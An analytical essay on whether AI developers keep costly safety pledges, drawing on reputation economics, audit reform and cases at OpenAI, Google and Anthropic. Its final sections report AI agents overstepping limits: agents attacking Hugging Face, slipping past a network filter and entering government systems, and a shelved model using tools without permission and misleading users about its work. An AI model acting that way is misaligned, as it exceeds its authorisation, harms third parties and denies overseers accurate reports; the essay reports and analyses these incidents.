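Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Soon after the pledges, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can still learn little if employees keep quiet, and exit agreements can silence people who have left.

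### Audit laws and the White House accord

A law requiring audits would stop a developer from skipping them. Illinois's SB 315 includes audit requirements, and Anthropic backed it, along with transparency bills in California and New York. Amodei has since written that transparency is no longer enough, according to The Decoder. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models.

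Gujarat's plants were also legally required to file audits, and those that didn't risked losing their water and electricity. They filed many audits, but these contained very little reliable information. Anyone reading an audit law should therefore check who picks the auditor, who pays and who re-checks the work before looking at the penalties.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors of AI systems to enroll with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. A registry could exclude incompetent auditors and give honest ones a reputation to protect. But Gujarat had also certified its auditors and could strike them off, and the threat did little because the regulator assumed their reports were unreliable and hardly looked at them. Without something like the colleges' surprise visits, a registry would depend mostly on complaints from clients and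 whistleblowers, and a client with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed in late September 2026, is weaker than either bill because it is voluntary. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording by partnering with a group like METR or with a firm it has done business with for years. OpenAI described its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

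### The case for letting developers choose

Developers can reasonably argue for picking their own evaluators, because most of what outsiders know so far came from cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI invited METR back twice and supplied data that it had not offered at first. An evaluator imposed on a company might get only what the rules required, and the company's lawyers would argue over each item.

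Competent evaluators are also scarce. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because measuring smoke and wastewater is routine and dozens of certified firms could do it. Few groups can judge whether a training run has taught a model to deceive, and they have no agreed method for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies' internal tests measure the risks they are meant to measure. An evaluator who already knows those tests can do this faster. Duflo and her colleagues acknowledged that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggested that longer assignments might suit such cases better.

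Secrecy also makes promises harder to check. A developer has to trust the people who see its training methods, because some of what they see would help criminals as well as competitors.

Reputation may make up for some of the lost independence. A small group like METR would lose most of its value if the public caught it hiding a finding. Duflo and her colleagues agree that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, even when the client hires them. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting honest without a regulator's oversight.

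These arguments support giving developers a say over who is qualified and trustworthy, but they are much weaker reasons to let a developer drop an evaluator after a bad report, which is the power that matters most when the gain from breaking a promise is large. A developer could object to particular evaluators in advance, and someone else could then draw one from the remaining names and pay the fee from a common fund. Surprise re-checks might be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's analyses, and stored transcripts, unlike smokestack emissions, should still be available two weeks later.

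## Relying on reputation

Proof of a breach deters a firm only if the firm would lose something as a result. All Ardley stands to lose is the $4 billion in future profit from customers who would leave. That figure depends on how much of its profit requires customers' trust and how long its managers expect to keep earning that profit.

### Why customers pay extra for a trusted name

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked whether the threat of losing customers can keep a firm honest when no court will enforce its promises and its managers don't value honesty. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. If a firm cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and never buy from that firm again.

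The threat of losing customers fails when competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then only covers its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes more money by selling one batch of shoddy goods at the full price and closing. Buyers who expect this will pay only what shoddy goods are worth, so no firm makes good ones.

The threat of losing future sales works if buyers pay a premium above cost. The firm keeps its word as long as the future premiums it expects, discounted to today, are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money". A higher premium also makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat collects it too and can expand its sales. But at an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium is large enough to deter cheating unless a cheat could sell more than about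 twenty times its honest output.

Rivals can't compete the premium away by cutting prices, since buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead, rivals spend the premium on things that are worthless without the firm's name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the profit, but it works like collateral because a firm that cheats loses what it spent. Klein and Leffler explain much advertising the same way. Customers can infer from an expensive campaign that the firm expects to earn the money back, which it can do only if they keep buying.

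*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, working paper 1980, journal article 1983) gives a formula for the premium over cost that makes it worthwhile for a firm to maintain quality. The premium equals the interest rate over the time between purchases, multiplied by the difference in cost between the good product and the worst one the firm could sell. For example, a washing machine might cost $500 to make well and $300 to make as badly as the law allows. If customers bought a new one every year, at 5 percent interest the premium would be $10. If they bought one every ten years, it would be $126, because a maker that cut quality would have the use of the $200 it saved for ten years before losing the next sale. If customers noticed a bad machine only half the time, the premium would double.

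### Working out L

Let r be the yearly profit that a firm earns only while people trust it (Han and colleagues used the same letter for the risk of a disaster). Let δ, the Greek letter delta, be the weight its managers put on a dollar of next year's profit. A dollar due in two years then has a weight of δ², and so on. A firm that loses its customers' trust for good therefore loses

L = rδ + rδ² + rδ³ + …

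Multiplying both sides by δ gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves L − δL = rδ, so

L = r × δ/(1 − δ)

Ardley earns $1 billion a year that depends on trust, and its managers use a δ of 0.8, so L is $4 billion.

Ardley's δ is 0.8 because interest is 5 percent and its managers see only an 84 percent chance each year that a good name will still be worth having the next year (0.84 divided by 1.05 is 0.8). If the firm were certain to go on earning the money, interest alone would give a δ of about 0.95 and an L of $20 billion. If the managers come to believe that one developer will soon win the contest and take the market regardless of its reputation, their 84 percent estimate might fall to about 52 percent, which would reduce δ to 0.5 and L to $1 billion.

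The table shows how this changes the bond Ardley would need if it gained $6 billion from a breach and had a 50% chance of being caught.

| What Ardley's managers expect | L | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| A good name will always matter | $20 billion | none |
| 84% chance each year that it still matters | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| The same, with r growing 10% a year | $6.7 billion | $5.3 billion |
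| The same, but customers come back after two years | $1.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 52% chance each year that it still matters | $1 billion | $11 billion |

Klein and Leffler found that reputation gives a growing firm a stronger reason to keep its promises, because the firm has more future sales to lose. That reason is weaker when customers quickly forgive broken promises.

Klein and Leffler show that a known end date is worse than a low discount factor (δ). In its last year, a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay the price premium that year, which leaves the firm with nothing to protect in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no premium is large enough to prevent cheating. If buyers know only that the firm will close some day, the premium can still prevent it.

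The relevant δ is that of the people who make the decision. Tolland's chief executive has a bonus that depends on this year's profit, so he may act as if δ were close to zero even if the company could last for decades.

### Who can take their business away

The formula assumes that a firm loses all of r if it commits a breach. For that to happen, customers must learn of the breach and know which firm committed it. The people harmed must also be able to take their business elsewhere, and enough of them must leave together.

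Tolland fails most of this test. The clinics pay it, but the harm falls on their patients, who aren't its customers and can't take their business elsewhere. A clinic that leaves has to move its files again, and its departure costs Tolland only about $10,000 a year in profit, 0.25% of the total. Each clinic might therefore stay even if every clinic would prefer that they all left.

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo could avoid a voyage by asking a trader in Palermo to sell his goods for him, but that agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the Maghribis prevented this by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other as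 agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. A cheat also lost his own protection, because the group did not consider it wrong for an agent to cheat him in return.

In Greif's theory, merchants who were not harmed have a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent with a clean record expects plenty of future work, so a modest payment is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat expects little work and so has less to lose (a lower L, in the terms used here), and any later employer would have to pay him more for the same honesty.

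Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account of the Maghribis, whom economists often cite as proof that trade can flourish without courts. They went back to the surviving letters, most of them from a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo, and found that Maghribi partners drew up deeds in court, sued one another in Jewish courts and sometimes turned to the Muslim authorities. Many also had Muslim partners, who would have been outside any boycott. News travelled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also did not always believe what they heard. One merchant in Sicily told his partner that he would never have joined him "had I listened to what people say".

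Much of the dispute concerns a letter that Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote in 1055. He complained that people answered his greetings by telling him he owed money. Greif interpreted the letter to mean that other traders had accused Abun of embezzlement and that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped using him as an agent. Edwards and Ogilvie found only one merchant in the letter who had broken off contact, and he was in Old Cairo. Within four years he and Abun were doing business again.

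Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* by citing another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody in "these lands" would go into partnership with him. Greif adds that he never denied that Maghribis used courts. His question is whether courts could keep a distant agent honest, and in all the sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also considers the Muslim partners exceptions, since only two of the 97 traders named in one leading merchant's letters were Muslims.

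In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some Maghribis belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. Both sides therefore agree that gossip discouraged cheating. A few hundred letters, many of them fragments, probably can't settle whether the whole community took part in boycotts. Anyone designing a promise today should not count on punishment spreading that far on its own.

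Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), studied merchants who dealt with a ruler instead of an agent. A ruler who invited foreign merchants to his port could later seize their goods. Suppose he collects £10 a year from each of 1,000 merchants and has a discount factor δ of 0.8. If he seizes one merchant's £200 cargo, he loses £40 of future revenue if only that merchant stays away, and £40,000 if all of them do.

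But a boycott is hard to sustain. When some merchants leave, those who keep trading in the port earn more, and the ruler can offer them special terms. Greif and his co-authors argue that merchant guilds solved this problem because they could punish members who broke an embargo. On this view, a ruler could benefit from a strong guild, since merchants who trusted his promise would bring more trade. Ogilvie questioned the argument in a 1995 comment, *Were Merchant Guilds Really Beneficial?* A guild strong enough to hold its members to an embargo can also keep out competitors and raise prices. Tolland's clinics would need an association with similar power, such as the right to fine a clinic that stayed after the others had voted to leave.

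### The climate targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets are a better guide than the pepper trade to how reputation works when a broken promise harms outsiders. A merchant had good reason to avoid a known cheat, who might cheat him next, but an airline passenger has much less reason to avoid an airline that has missed its emissions target, because the flight is just as good. People harmed by an AI developer's broken safety promise may likewise never have been its customers.

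*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data from firms. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. Together, these companies produced about 5 percent of the world's emissions.

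By their own reports, 633 companies (61 percent) met their climate targets and 88 (8.5 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped mentioning their targets before the outcomes were due. Finland's national airline, Finnair, was one of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2020, its financial statements omitted the old goal, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

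Some of the companies that stopped mentioning their target had replaced it with a tougher one. But among those that had promised an absolute cut, 63 percent would have missed it, according to their own figures. The pandemic doesn't explain most of these cases, since only 15 percent of the 320 companies dropped their targets in 2020.

The press reported on three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and on none of the vanished targets. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. So had 23 others whose failures the press did not report. If press coverage had been the only way for a failure to hurt a company, the probability of harm, p, would have been about 3 percent. The company's stake would then have had to be 29 times whatever it saved by missing the target for the threat of coverage to deter it.

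Share prices and trading volumes did not change measurably when the outcomes were published. Companies that missed their targets got no more environmental proposals from shareholders, and no worse press coverage, than companies that met them. Their environmental ratings did not fall either, except at one agency, which marked down companies that had missed easy targets. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports or were making allowances for the pandemic.

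Announcing a target, however, had brought companies more favorable media coverage and higher environmental ratings, though share prices barely moved. Investors seem to have treated the targets as cheap talk throughout. Journalists and rating agencies gave companies credit for their promises and did not withdraw it when the companies broke them. In terms of the formula, the companies benefited from being trusted, but did not lose that benefit after a breach.

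The two failures that made headlines suggest that publicity can hurt. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2 percent worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. But two cases can't rule out other causes. Both companies had also been open about missing their targets, and if the press reports only the failures that companies admit, other companies have a reason to hide theirs.

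The 633 successes don't show that reputation works. Success rates were highest in industries such as health care and finance, which emit relatively little, so keeping the promise was probably cheap. In the energy industry, about 39 percent of companies let the target disappear. The companies also reported the data themselves and may have exaggerated their progress. Still, *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk. Some firms now back their targets with bonds on which they owe more interest if they miss, so a miss costs them money even if the news doesn't cover it.

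### Do contracts weaken reputation?

Legal enforcement might make reputation less effective, because customers have less need to care about a firm's good name if a court will enforce its promises. Shapiro's model supports part of this. If the law raises the minimum standard for washing machines, so that the worst legal machine costs $400 to make instead of $300, the premium on a machine that lasts ten years falls from $126 to $63, and an established maker's reputation is worth less. But the maker also saves only $100 by cheating instead of $200, so its promise is as credible as before and customers pay less for it. People who wanted a cheaper machine below the new standard can no longer buy one.

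More worryingly, the climate data show that in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 57 percent of companies met their targets and 34 percent let them disappear, compared with 71 percent and 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it publicly, and that companies in countries without such rules may report their results less accurately. The countries differ in many other ways, so these figures can't show that the rules caused the difference.

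The Maghribi letters contain better evidence that courts and reputation can help each other. Greif writes that courts made cheating public and helped define what counted as cheating. They probably also reduced the need for boycotts by settling disputes over facts a judge could check, such as unpaid debts. Edwards and Ogilvie, who disagree with Greif, describe friends who did business informally for a lifetime and also drew up a formal partnership for each venture. When one Tunisian merchant's partner died owing him money, the merchant had a court certify the partner's letters and made three copies.

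Businesses can also have contracts and hardly use them. Klein and Leffler cite a 1963 study by Stewart Macaulay, which found that firms seldom relied on formal contracts or legal threats in dealing with one another, and kept their promises mainly to avoid losing future business. Edwards and Ogilvie cite the same study for its account of buyers gossiping about bad suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs.

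A contract's terms probably determine whether it helps reputation or replaces it. If Tolland's contract had said that renting out records counted as selling them, the clinics could have agreed at once that the insurer's deal was a breach. If it had set a small fixed payment as full compensation, many might have taken the money and stayed.

To guard against targets vanishing, as the climate targets did, a firm could also promise to report on a fixed date whether it had met its original target, even if it had since replaced or withdrawn it, and agree that silence would count as a breach. Jiang and colleagues make a similar proposal, that companies announce the results of their climate targets on dates set in advance, as they already do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

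## What AI developers did when their public pledges became costly

Jiang and colleagues could check the climate targets because each company had named a figure and a year. AI developers' promises rarely include either, so anyone scoring them must first decide what counts as keeping them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets such criteria for eight commitments from 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July of that year. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, to pay outsiders who reported flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House attached no penalty to breaking the commitments and set up no way of checking whether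 companies kept them.

Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items in the White House's own words. They searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each item the documents showed it had fulfilled. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and item. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

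The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, while Anthropic scored 80 percent and Apple 13 percent. The companies did best on labeling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent, but many that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they report. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which buyers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a government institute test their models directly.

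These scores measure disclosure, although only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It could also earn points for statements that nobody had checked. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The scores also can't show whether a company did something because it had promised to. Nor do they separate promises that had become hard to keep by 2024 from easy ones, the distinction that matters most for judging the next promise.

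### OpenAI's promises about computing power and rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

When OpenAI made the promise, ChatGPT was eight months old and chips were scarce. A chip running safety experiments couldn't serve customers or train the next model, so the promise soon became expensive to keep. In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever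 also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he did not address the complaint about chips.

OpenAI could argue that it had not broken its July 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. Read literally, the pledge let OpenAI give the work almost nothing for three years and everything in the fourth, which ends in July 2027. The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount at 20 percent of what OpenAI had in July 2023, a shrinking share of its total as it added data centers. Outsiders didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had, so they could learn of a shortfall only if employees talked. They could have checked a pledge that specified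 a number of chip-hours per quarter and named an auditor to count them.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it would work out the specifics case by case, and that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

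For this clause, G is nearly all of OpenAI's future business. OpenAI posted nothing that it would forfeit, and customers have no reason to leave a company for continuing to compete. OpenAI alone judges whether the rival's values are sound, whether the rival is careful enough and whether it is close to building AGI. With no stake and no enforcer, the clause depends entirely on the goodwill of whoever runs OpenAI at the time. Through 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched competing flagship models within weeks of each other, and OpenAI showed no sign of regarding Anthropic as a project to assist.

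The clause may still have done some good by attracting researchers who cared about safety, some of whom later spoke up. But OpenAI got that benefit from making the promise, whether or not it would ever keep it.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google made its weapons pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June it published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

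That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may have cost it less than the contract's full value.

Google deleted the list in February 2025. By then Microsoft and Amazon had large defense businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with defense contractors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that a global competition for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should be the leaders. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

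Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million was less than 0.1 percent of a year's revenue. Google may have expected far more defense work later. Even so, to give up a seven-year-old promise for so little immediate gain, it must have expected to lose even less.

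In 2018 Google's employees gave it a reason to keep its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, because it needed their skills and they were willing to quit. That threat had weakened by April 2024, when Google fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Alphabet's shares fell the day after it dropped the pledge, but it had published disappointing results at the same time.

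### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Later safety frameworks followed its pattern, and the policy affected Anthropic's conduct while compliance was only moderately burdensome. In May 2025, the company launched Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra blocks on questions about weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

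A 2024 revision of Anthropic's safety policy also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing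 ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so Kaplan's argument could have been made then. The biggest change was in G. Anthropic had very little revenue to lose in 2023, but by April 2026 its sales were running at $30 billion a year. In its defense, the company rewrote the policy in public and explained why, unlike the firms whose climate targets vanished. But if a company can rewrite a promise just before it binds, the promise gives outsiders little more than a warning. State laws now require some developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can still publish a weaker one.

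### The two limits Anthropic kept

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who wanted Anthropic to drop two other restrictions. Anthropic's refusal is the most expensive example so far of an AI developer keeping its word.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, which it described in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons". It said it supported every other lawful use.

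Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At the meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

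The department argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department's lawyers told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused during active operations.

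Losing the $200 million contract cost Anthropic little, since its full value was about 4 percent of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The label threatened much more, because military suppliers could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so most customers were unaffected. Anthropic has nevertheless claimed billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has tested, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune reported. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's threat to blacklist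 Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the dispute among the risks to investors.

Hegseth's threat increased G, the gain from breaking the promise, because breaking it would have saved Anthropic from the label as well as preserving the contract. Anthropic still refused, although nothing forced it to. It had posted no bond and could have changed its terms that afternoon.

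Reputation partly explains Anthropic's decision. CNBC reported that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store that weekend. Anthropic also depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, many of whom joined because of its stated principles. Its founders control most of the votes, so no outside investor could have overruled Amodei. But nobody could have been confident in February that the goodwill would outweigh the harm from the label. The simplest explanation is that the people in charge meant what they had said.

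The two limits were also less of a burden on Anthropic than a pause would have been. They ruled out particular uses by one customer and left the company free to train and sell better models as fast as it could. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the label. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping the limits in the same week that it gave up a promise to pause that might have put it behind its competitors.

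#### How the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the broader label was "unlawful retaliation" and permanently blocked it (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the department had wanted to make a public example of the company for speaking out, in breach of the First Amendment.

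On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, unlike the first, covers a supplier with no hostile intent. They also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

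The majority's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants to make such a limit hard to abandon. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A limit trained into a model is more credible than a line in a contract because the company can't waive it quickly, but on the majority's view, that same quality helps make the supplier a risk.

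On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second label still stands, and military contractors who use Claude in their work for the department risk breaching their contracts.

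The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic and its products were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same account cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. If so, the department needed Claude more than its public position suggested, which may have made refusing a little safer for Anthropic.

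### How far promises explain the pauses of 2026

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back work they wanted to do. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Associated Press, all from August and September 2026.

| Made public | What the company held back | What had happened |
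|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| August 18 | OpenAI: two weeks of training aimed at upcoming releases, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| August 31 | Anthropic: outside hacking tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests |
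| By September 25 | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had slipped past a network filter on September 20, and others had probed US government sites |
| September 28 | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly on internal tests of honesty and obedience |

OpenAI's safety framework best explains the first decision. The 2025 version said that a model at the "Critical" level needed safeguards during development as well as before release, and that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI could have announced nothing in August, since outsiders had no way to test Astra. However, it paused only the work that lacked stronger controls, and less than four weeks later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group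 of testers.

Scandal is a better explanation for the August 18 pause. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet. The September pause also followed bad publicity. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed government sites, although OpenAI gave the September 20 incident as its reason. According to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* (2026), one of its agents got into government systems in Australia without permission, and OpenAI apologized for how it had handled and reported the incident.

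Legal risk added to the pressure. Courts haven't settled who is responsible when an AI agent breaks into a computer, but a company that knew about the problem and carried on would be harder to defend. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in early September. By the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, which Axios said had been under way for weeks.

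These explanations are difficult to separate from outside because a pause after a visible accident fits all of them, but the cost of the pauses helps somewhat. The launch of GPT-5.6 appears to have added about $10 billion a year to OpenAI's sales. If the August pause delayed a model worth as much by two weeks, OpenAI lost about $400 million in sales, or 4 percent of its third-quarter revenue, which is far less than Ardley's $6 billion. Anthropic seems to have lost even less, since it paused only some of its training environments and launched new models on September 1 and September 22. Avoiding another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been worth that much to either company even if it had made no promise.

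#### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to call off GPT-6.1 Astra was more unusual. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It had built the model to work more independently and persist when it met obstacles, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In testing, the model sometimes took this persistence too far, trying to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had not fully met the company's standard. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) also mentions honesty among the failed tests.

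OpenAI deserves credit for testing for these faults and acting on the results, but its published framework hardly explains the decision. The 2025 version set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. An agent that oversteps its permissions and misreports its work doesn't clearly fall under any of them. The standard Jain described was therefore mostly internal, and OpenAI could have changed it without telling anyone.

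Self-interest explains more of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and releasing such a model weeks after the incidents on government sites would have been commercially reckless. s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* discusses the decision alongside incidents involving the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was also one of the easier times to be strict, because OpenAI gave up only an upgrade. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and can use the shelved model as a base for further training.

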